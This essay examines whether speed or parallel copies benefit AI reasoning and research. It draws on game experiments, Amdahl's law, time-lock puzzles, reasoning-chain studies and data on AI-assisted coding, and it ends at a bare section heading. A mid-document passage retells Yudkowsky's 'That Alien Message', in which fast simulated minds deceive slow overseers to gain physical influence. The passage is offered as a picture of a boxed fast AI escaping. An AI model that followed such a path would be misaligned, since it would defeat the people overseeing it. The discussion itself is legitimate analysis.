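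Researchers trained a small language model with 4 billion weights in three ways to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses busy roads. In the first, the game waited for the model during training. In the second, the model had to act within a fixed thinking limit. In the third, it trained on a live clock that started slow and gradually sped up, and it could choose how long to think. The researchers then tested all three versions on a live clock with a new task, crossing the roads and coming back. They measured time in tokens, so the cars moved each time the model wrote a set number of them.

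| Training | Tokens between updates | Won | Failed by action | Failed by inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Game waits | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed limit | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Live clock | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Live clock | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The version that trained without a clock never made a losing move, but at the fastest setting a car hit it every time. The fixed limit kept the model from thinking too long, but it often had to move before it had worked out where the cars would be. The version that trained on a live clock could respond quickly to an approaching car and think for longer when it was safe to wait. It also received new observations while reasoning, so it could change its planned move before making it.

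All three versions ran at the same speed, so the difference between winning none of the games and winning 69 per cent came from how they used their time. The best time to answer changes from moment to moment, and a mind has to learn to estimate it. A mind that suddenly ran much faster or slower might have to learn this again. The evidence comes from one small model in simple games, though the researchers found similar benefits in Snake.

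### Thinking before the clock starts

A deadline limits only the thinking a mind does after it sees the situation. In the illustration, the slow mind could get no more than 0.25 when it started from nothing. Suppose it had already spent a minute on the same kind of problem, and all of that work carried over. It would begin with an answer of quality 0.63 and would do best to give that answer at once. That is more than twice the fast mind's 0.28. Chess players prepare similarly by memorising openings, which lets them play the first moves of a game quickly and well.

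Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol, which performed very poorly in real time, to teach Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and tried other moves from saved positions with the clock paused or slowed. It then wrote short instructions for Jev, such as keeping an escape route open in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. The researchers adopted new instructions only if those instructions raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

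After two rounds, Jev's average live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Jev recovered nearly three-quarters of what it had lost in moving from paused to live games, but still scored far below the 43.9 that GPT-6.1-sol achieved with the games paused. The gains depended on practice, since after one round, instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote only from studying the failures left Jev at 13.1, while instructions that both models had tested raised its score to 19.4.

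The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models. StartLux 4B's average rose from 12.2 to 25.1, but most of the gain came from one game, Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 65. The method also requires returning to a saved position and trying again, which a robot in a burning building can't do.

A slow model can also write an ordinary computer program in advance and leave every decision to it. In *Program Distillation*, language models wrote and revised programs for 27 simple games and control problems, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best set of programs scored 0.728, the best conventional learning method scored 0.656, and the better of two decision models similar to Jev scored 0.239. The language model took 23 hours to produce the programs, which then completed all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor. The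 decision model took more than three days on a graphics card. Tasks of this kind normally wait for the player's next move, so the scores reflect the quality of the programs, with no penalty for delay.

Programs work less well when good play is hard to reduce to rules. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, write programs to play three live games. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, a short program can search all routes through the traffic. With 8,000 tokens of thinking time per step, programs scored 0.70 out of 1, while R1 scored 0.23 when it planned its moves itself. In Snake, the programs looked only a few moves ahead and scored 0.18, while a model that simply reacted to each new position scored 0.48.

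**A fast actor with a slow planner.** In a third method, Wen and colleagues ran two models at once. R1 planned ahead during the game, while DeepSeek's V3, which answers without long reasoning, chose a move at every step without waiting for R1 to finish. V3 could read R1's unfinished reasoning, so it could use part of a plan before the rest was ready. The table gives average scores across the three games.

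| Tokens per step | Fast model alone | Slow planner alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

With plenty of time, the pair did about as well as the planner alone. With little time, the planner was almost useless alone, but its unfinished reasoning still helped the fast model choose better moves. The pair used more computation than either model alone, but that doesn't explain most of the gain. When the researchers limited the pair's total throughput, it still beat both single models in all three games. The pair also won when the researchers measured time in minutes instead of tokens, although in that test the games advanced only once every six minutes.

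The rescue agents in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* combined preparation with this division of labour. A language model listed the objects to save, in order, and the agent worked through the list without stopping to ask what to do next. This alone saved 40% of the objects' value, compared with 25% for the best language model that stopped to think before each action. Adding a second model, which checked the current action in the background and corrected it if conditions had changed, raised the figure to 44%, close to the 49% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved in a static environment.

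A plan prepared in advance can also go out of date. In the rescue simulation, the agent compared the current scene with the one it had planned for and made a new list when the two differed too much. Replanning takes time, so it helps less when conditions change faster than the planner can respond. Schneider and colleagues tested the fast-and-slow pairing on much shorter deadlines, of 50 to 400 tokens per update, and it earned on average only 18 per cent of the available reward on new tasks. Models trained under time pressure did far better. The pairing's small model had trained only on games that waited for it, so the result may reflect its lack of practice as much as a weakness in the pairing.

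## One faster mind or many minds at once

A fast model paired with a slow planner is a team of two minds. With enough computing power, someone could also run a thousand copies of one mind. Adding copies is easier than making one mind faster, but it raises throughput without raising serial speed.

The serial depth of a task is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Suppose a task takes 1,000 hours of thought. Fifty of those hours form a single chain, and the rest of the work divides freely. A mind running a thousand times faster finishes in one hour. A thousand copies need 50 hours for the chain and about one more for everything else. In general, if a share s of the work is serial, N copies finish it faster than one by a factor of

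1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With s = 0.05, a thousand copies are 19.6 times as fast as one, and even a million copies are slightly less than 20 times as fast.

### Serial causal depth

Yudkowsky argued that what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is mainly time. He described time as an economic resource, "the ability for events to happen one after another", and suggested "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name. Someone had to discover electricity before anyone could invent the transistor, however many inventors were available. He also pointed out that Intel hadn't doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, though it could have done so at some expense. He inferred that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that depend on earlier ones.

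Neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons take part. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. If you recognise a face in half a second, your brain has done it in at most about 50 steps in a row. A thousand copies of your brain would still be limited to about a hundred steps in a row each second, while one brain running a thousand times faster could complete about 100,000.

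Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence than a human conversation can. Yudkowsky estimated that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest conversation would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks. A processor from 2013 gets through about 10<sup>14</sup> events in a day, but each event is as simple as a multiplication, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast a computer could think.

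### A puzzle that more computers don't help with

In 1996, the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a puzzle that consists almost entirely of serial depth. The setter multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n and a number of steps, t. The solver starts with 2 and repeatedly squares it, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

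w<sub>0</sub> = 2, w<sub>i+1</sub> = w<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> mod n.

With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253 and the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236. Nobody can square 81 until the previous step has produced it, so a second computer doesn't help. But anyone who knows p and q, as the setter does, can work out the final number in a few thousand steps, even if t is in the trillions. The setter uses that number to scramble a message, which then stays secret until someone has done all the squarings. This is why it is called a "time-lock puzzle".

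Rivest set a time-lock puzzle in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It needed about 80 trillion squarings, and he meant it to last 35 years, allowing for about six doublings of computer speed by 2034. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it in April 2019. Fabrot's computer took three years and three months, according to Rivest's slides for the prize-giving, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* describes the computer's processor as an ordinary Intel i7. A team called Cryptophage finished less than a month later, after only two months of computing. It used a new method of squaring and an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular job.

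These times imply that Fabrot's computer did about 780,000 squarings a second and Cryptophage's about 15 million. Both worked through the same 80 trillion steps, so Cryptophage took less time because its serial speed was about twenty times higher. Some of that speed came from parallel work, since squaring a very long number involves many small multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. This shortens each step but leaves the number of steps unchanged. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* concludes that Rivest's original estimate was out by a factor of ten. He misjudged how fast one squaring would become, but he was right to assume that nobody would find a way round the squarings.

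### What complexity theory has proved

As Schmeh (2019) notes, the squarings have to be done in order as far as anyone knows, but no one has proved that there is no other way. Anyone who found p and q from n could use the setter's shortcut, and many computers can share the work of searching for prime factors.

It is generally hard to prove that a problem can only be solved through a long sequence of steps. Some problems can be solved much faster when many processors share the work. One processor needs 999,999 additions to add up a million numbers, but half a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. For other problems, known as P-complete, no one has found a comparable speedup. If anyone found one for a single P-complete problem, every problem a computer can solve in reasonable time would have one too. Most computer scientists think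 this is very unlikely, but they haven't been able to rule it out.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies these ideas to machine learning. Its examples of inherently serial problems include simulating physical systems, making a series of decisions and answering questions that take several steps of reasoning. This classification is probably right for practical purposes, but the claim that these problems are inherently serial depends on the unproven assumption.

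### Work that divides

A thousand people can open a four-digit lock as quickly as one person working a thousand times faster. There are 10,000 codes, so each person needs to try only ten. The same goes for any task that consists of independent attempts and has a reliable way to recognise success, since the trial-and-error formula depends on the number of attempts, not on who makes them.

Much of the benefit disappears without a reliable check. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, then compared ways of choosing which program to submit. The table shows how many of the 500 submissions were correct for each method, with a single attempt by the same models for comparison.

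| Method of choosing | Correct submissions |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice to make | 419 |
| The model reads all three programs and picks one | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the model fails to pick | 437 |
| Run all three on the task's public test examples and keep the best | 453 |

The last three rows use the same programs. When the model chose among three attempts, the results were worse than with a single attempt, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Choosing by running the programs on the supplied examples was more accurate and took less computation. The mathematics problems came with no such examples. There, the model's judgement gave 186 correct answers out of 292, about the same as the 182 from a majority vote.

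Even when answers can be checked perfectly, more attempts mainly help with problems the model already had a fair chance of solving. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computing.

### Longer chains against more chains

Researchers have compared the two uses of computing power directly by giving a model a fixed number of tokens for either one long chain of reasoning or several short ones. They usually present this as a question about efficiency, but it also fits the comparison between speed and copies, because six copies writing 4,000 tokens each finish at the same time as one mind that runs six times faster and writes 24,000.

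Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). In the parallel version, the model made three, six or nine separate attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each and took a vote. In the sequential version, each attempt built on the one before. The sequential version scored higher in 43 of the 45 comparisons. These are the results for six attempts on the 2025 mathematics problems and the science questions.

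| Model | Mathematics, sequential | Mathematics, parallel | Science, sequential | Science, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The advantage is large in mathematics and mostly small in science. One likely reason is that each separate attempt is limited to 4,096 tokens. If a hard mathematics problem needs more than that, every attempt stops before it reaches an answer, and voting among unfinished attempts can't help much. The mathematics set also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth over three percentage points.

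Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They tested three small models and lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait", as Zhao and colleagues did. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model normally wrote 385 tokens and got 82.2 per cent right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000. When it instead divided 16,000 tokens among separate attempts and chose the answer by vote, its accuracy was about 10 points higher than normal.

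These results are compatible if a chain of reasoning must reach a certain length to be useful and gains little beyond that. The small models had finished their school problems long before 16,000 tokens, so extra length helped little and new attempts helped more.

An experiment by Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, supports this explanation. They gave models a shuffled list of links between numbered points and asked which of two end points was connected to a starting point. The route passed through a series of junctions with short paths, long paths and dead ends. A small model trained to write out only the shortest route couldn't tell in advance which path was short, so it had to guess at every junction. Its chance of getting through d sections without a wrong turn was about

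1 / (3 × 4<sup>d−1</sup>),

which is 1 in 48 for three sections and 1 in 768 for five. By the trial-and-error formula, a 90 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 110 attempts for three sections and nearly 1,800 for five. A model of the same size that had learned to search and turn back solved every problem in one longer chain.

Larger reasoning models showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and more chains helped only beyond that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they studied only one kind of problem, and that the best mix of longer chains and more chains may differ for others. *L1* (2025) also reports that, on ordinary mathematics problems, voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning with the same number of tokens, though voting raised some models' scores by over 10 per cent.

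None of this gives copies an advantage over speed, because a mind that runs six times faster can make six separate attempts, one after another, in the time six copies take to make one each. If longer reasoning has stopped helping, the faster mind can discard its work and start again, which is easy for a language model. Six copies cannot produce a single chain of reasoning as long as the faster mind's in the same time. For pure thought, a speed-up of k is at least as useful as k copies, provided the mind knows when to start again.

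### Copies that work together

Running separate attempts is the simplest way to use many minds, but often not the best. Suppose the route in the puzzle has 100 links, with a different copy at each point. Each copy finds out which point comes next, then asks the copy there what lies beyond it. In each later exchange, it asks the copy at the farthest point it knows. Each copy therefore knows the route two links ahead after one exchange, then four, then eight, and after seven exchanges the copies know the whole route. A task that short, isolated chains of reasoning can't solve may therefore be easy for copies that share their results.

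Language models have gained little from talking to one another. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compared results from nine studies of systems in which several models exchange messages. On average, these systems scored about four percentage points lower than a single model that made repeated attempts or had a similar budget. In one of the studies, five models that debated before answering were right 71.5 per cent of the time, which was better than a single answer (67.0 per cent) but worse than a vote among five answers without debate (74.7 per cent).

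A simple model explains how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round, a model with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and a model with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the models start out right, the round changes that share by (1 − p)a − pb, which is positive only if

p < a / (a + b).

If discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones, it helps a group that is right less than two-thirds of the time and harms a group that is right more often. Yang and colleagues derive the same condition for a single model that revises its own answer, so a faster mind that keeps reconsidering can also become less accurate.

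Dividing up the work also takes time. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that systems of parallel agents often fall short of the expected speed-up and can be slower than one agent doing everything in turn. Theorists disagree about how far this generalises. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), one group argues that a single agent makes better use of information for the same amount of reasoning, while another proves that the advantage of several agents grows as tasks get longer and wider. The two arguments rest on different assumptions about what is lost when one agent hands its work to the next.

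### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth strong player advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

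Yudkowsky thought the game showed that many minds can combine, but inefficiently. He judged that the World Team played far better than its best members could have played alone. Yet it lost to one player, whose brain had about a ten-thousandth as many synapses as the voters' brains combined.

He conceded that the comparison is unfair because many of the voters were too weak to contribute much. He later added that the evidence is substantially weaker because Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's online discussions during the game, while the team couldn't see what Kasparov was thinking. Each side had roughly a day for each move, so Kasparov's advantage was skill rather than speed.

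Copies of an AI system would avoid some of the World Team's problems. A player who had analysed a position could pass on the result only in words, which couldn't give teammates the same understanding. An AI system can start a hundred copies from the same point in its reasoning, and each can explore a different continuation. The copies would all be as strong as the original, but they would also share its blind spots.

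### Can a million researchers speed up research?

Yudkowsky thought science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. His evidence was that progress seemed no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admitted this was an outsider's impression. Progress may not have sped up because research depends on steps that must happen in sequence, but harder problems or wasteful institutions could also explain it, and he leaned towards wasteful institutions.

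The economist Phil Trammell (2026) makes this question part of a model of economic growth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce no more than one would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

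He argues that two things limit how much AI research can be done in parallel. First, experiments have serial depth, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More computers allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes new technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. He calls whatever helps them do this "parallelization technology". At any moment, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use.

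Standard models assume that if AI systems could do AI research, better systems would supply more researchers, who would build still better systems, and progress would keep accelerating as long as new ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly. In Trammell's model, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which standard models leave out.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
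|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Progress accelerates as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is most likely. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them. He also thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code, records and context immediately. Easier coordination could bring a large one-off gain, but a fast-growing population of AI researchers might still reach the new coordination limit. He expects copies of today's models to think too much alike, and suggests that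 a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He writes that the speed at which parallelization technology improves "has barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

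## When a fast thinker has to wait for the world

Even a researcher who works alone spends part of most projects waiting. Suppose a biologist needs 20 experiments to solve a problem. She spends three weeks planning each one, and then her cells take two weeks to grow, so the project takes 100 weeks. If her mind ran a hundred times faster, she could plan each experiment in about five hours, but the cells would still need two weeks, so the project would take almost 41 weeks.

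Amdahl's law, which gives the benefit of adding copies of a mind, also gives the benefit of speeding one up. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and the mind runs k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Here p is 0.6 and k is 100, so the gain is about 2.5. Thinking even faster would barely help the biologist, because she would still spend 40 weeks waiting for cells even if she thought instantly.

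| Share of time spent thinking | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The formula assumes that thinking and waiting don't overlap. If the biologist does some of her planning while the cells grow, speeding up that planning saves no time. The formula also assumes that she runs the same 20 experiments however fast she thinks, but a faster thinker might not need all of them.

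### Astronomers and mathematicians

The share of time spent thinking varies between fields. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky suggested that doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". High-energy physicists similarly have to wait for particle accelerators. But almost nothing limits mathematicians except how fast they think.

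Most fields are somewhere in between, and Yudkowsky proposed judging whether equipment or thought limits them more by checking whether the equipment sits idle. Observatories and accelerators schedule every minute of their equipment's time, but most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main limit, nobody would leave it idle. He concluded that thought limits most research.

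This is good evidence that faster researchers would help, but not that they would help enormously. A laboratory that opens for eight hours a day can at most triple its hours. After that, the equipment is always busy, and the researchers have to wait for it just as astronomers do. Some experiments, such as growing the biologist's cells, already continue overnight.

Yudkowsky also explained why thought might be the limit now but not always. Laboratories can buy better instruments but not faster brains, so nobody has had much reason to build instruments that outpace human researchers. With faster minds, investors would put more money into faster equipment because it would save a larger share of a project's time. If the biologist could grow her cells in one week instead of two, her project would shrink from 100 weeks to 80 at normal speed, but from 41 weeks to 21 after the hundredfold speed-up.

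But building equipment takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, so progress could be slow in the meantime. Yudkowsky once expected faster computers to drive explosive growth in machine intelligence. By 2013 he thought hardware speed probably wouldn't be a key continuing factor, and he expected more from better algorithms.

### Thinking in place of experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his Technium essay *Thinkism*, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the next day.

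Kelly argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and no one can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster, but researchers still have to test them against real cells. He thinks even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects AI to speed up science, but not instantly.

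Kelly has a strong case about how long each experiment takes, but the length of a project also depends on the number of experiments. If a project needs m experiments, each with a wait of w and an amount of thinking that takes h at normal speed, the total time is

m × (w + h/k).

Speed reduces only the last term directly, but extra thinking might also reduce m. Suppose the biologist thinks ten times as much about each experiment as before, which takes her about two days per experiment at a hundred times normal speed. The cells grow no faster, but if the extra thought lets her choose five experiments that tell her as much as the original 20, she finishes in 11.5 weeks, nearly nine times faster than at normal speed.

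This is close to Yudkowsky's reply to the argument about slow instruments. He expected fast thinkers to get more out of existing data and to plan each physical action carefully, including actions that would give them faster ways to affect the world. He preferred to picture a fast mind as a high-speed civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, and thought the image of a spirit trapped in a statue was misleading.

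In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier calculated from existing observations of Uranus that an unknown planet must be pulling on it. Astronomers in Berlin looked where he told them to and found Neptune the same night. Le Verrier later noticed that Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory of gravity predicted. He inferred that there was another planet near the Sun, but no such planet exists. The discrepancy came from a flaw in Newton's theory, which Einstein corrected in 1915. Le Verrier's reasoning was similar in both cases, and astronomers had to look for each planet to find out whether he was right.

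In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a much more extreme case. People in a world where the average IQ is 140 receive pictures from another universe, encoded in the flickering of stars at one bit a second. Each picture contains about four million bits, and they have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. By the fifth picture, their theory of the other universe's physics predicts almost exactly what they see.

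The humans eventually realise that they are living in a computer simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens. They get access to the aliens' internet, order materials from the aliens' laboratories, and trick one of the aliens into mixing them to make tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans, most of whom spend it frozen, but only three days for the aliens.

The story is partly a reply to people who say there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the limit is far higher than people assume. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so in principle 40 bits could pick out one theory from a trillion. He claims a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

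Even if a superintelligence considered Einstein's theory of gravity while watching a video of an apple falling on Earth, it would need some other observation to confirm that theory over Newton's. The two theories' predictions for the apple differ by about one part in a billion, which is far too little to show up in an ordinary video. We can't use the story to settle how much information real data contains, since Yudkowsky decided how informative the pictures would be. The humans in it are also much smarter than the aliens, so their success isn't due to speed alone. But the story does illustrate that a fast mind can wait for what seems like an eternity and still finish quickly by the outside clock.

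Protein folding provides a partial test of these ideas. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes an argument that if thought alone could predict the shapes of proteins, technology for building things molecule by molecule would probably follow soon. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins by learning from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, so existing data contained more than people had extracted. The molecular building technology hasn't followed. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program rather than a fast general mind, but it fits Kelly's view that a good prediction still leaves much physical work to do.

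### More code, but not much more software

AI has already made one part of software development much faster, so we can see what has happened to the rest. Most of the evidence is about the volume of work rather than its speed.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that developers submit for review). The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

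This measures volume, and AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The results for speed were less encouraging. Average review times rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI. The company had more than three times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

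The company responded by having AI review more of its code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. This sped up some of the slow part of the project, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That doesn't show that the AI reviews were as good, because many faults don't lead anyone to undo a change. He and colleagues also didn't measure how useful the extra code was.

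Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output closer to the point where it reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program packaged for users.

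| Type of output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how restrictive this is, suppose that AI's output X and human effort H matter equally at some stage. The result of that stage is then

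Y = (½X<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent, and even unlimited AI output raises it by only 26 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, both threes in the formula would become ones, making it the same as Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, and unlimited AI output could double Y. The estimate of 0.25 therefore implies a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law does.

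The figures in the table all measure volume, and none measures how long a project took from start to release. Bottlenecks may not be the whole explanation. AI might also write more lines of code to do the same job, or encourage people to start projects that aren't worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

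In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its development that it could attribute to AI, although Claude writes most of the code the company merges. Both can be true because faster coding shortens only part of development. If writing code had taken up 30 per cent of development time, even instant coding would have made development only 1.4 times faster. The finding also does not rule out large gains that fall short of doubling.

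None of this is direct evidence of what would happen if the developers themselves thought faster. They were delegating work to AI systems, sometimes several at once, whose strengths differed from their own. A developer who thought ten times faster could also review code ten times faster, which would remove much of the bottleneck.

### If slow researchers would achieve less

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland argue that people who expect little benefit from faster researchers should consider what would happen if researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary AI companies that use the same total amount of computing.

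| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading AI company today | A mixture, including some of the best | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

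AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect it to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of about twentyfold.

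The argument is weakest where it assumes that the two steps have similar effects. If thinking takes up 60 per cent of a project's time, slowing it down 50 times makes the project take about 30 times as long, but speeding it up 50 times makes the project only 2.4 times faster. Someone who believes in bottlenecks can therefore agree that SlowCorp would achieve very little and still expect only a modest gain for AutomatedCorp. Thinking would have to take up about 97 per cent of the time for a fiftyfold increase in its speed to produce a twentyfold gain by itself. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, so speed wouldn't have to produce the whole gain, though there are limits to dividing research among so many minds.

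Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this objection that uses wheat farming as an analogy. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water wouldn't grow much more. They doubt that AI research works like this, because the computing power available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years with no obvious point where more stopped helping.

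They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose researchers are less able. The aliens could use the same argument about bottlenecks to conclude that thinking at our speed wouldn't help them much, and they would be wrong. Unless we have reason to believe that our speed is special, we should expect the argument to be wrong about thinking faster than we do, too.

But the aliens could check how they spend their time. If their projects were like the biologist's, they would spend nearly 99 per cent of it thinking, and could correctly predict that speeding up would help them a great deal. We can check our own time in the same way, but that wouldn't settle how much speeding up would help us, because we still wouldn't know how many experiments a faster researcher could avoid. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that it would be more reliable to vary the amount of research labour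 and measure the results.

Companies also adapt to the resources they have. If SlowCorp suddenly had to do a year's research in a week, it would be stuck with methods designed for people with more time. A company that had always been short of thinking time would have automated more of its experiments and might do much better. The gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp may therefore exaggerate the value of speed.

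A commenter on *Slow corporations* argued that the real limit is the number of experiments researchers can run on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. Faster thinking doesn't provide the computing power to run more of them. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could work on smaller models instead. He estimated that using a thousandth of the computing power for training would set it back by the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which very fast researchers might soon make up. The commenter doubted that researchers could learn enough from small models. Training models on human feedback and teaching them to use tools and reason at length have brought large gains, but the commenter thought that models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, might have been too weak to reveal these methods, however many experiments researchers ran.

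## Fast systems competing with and reacting to one another

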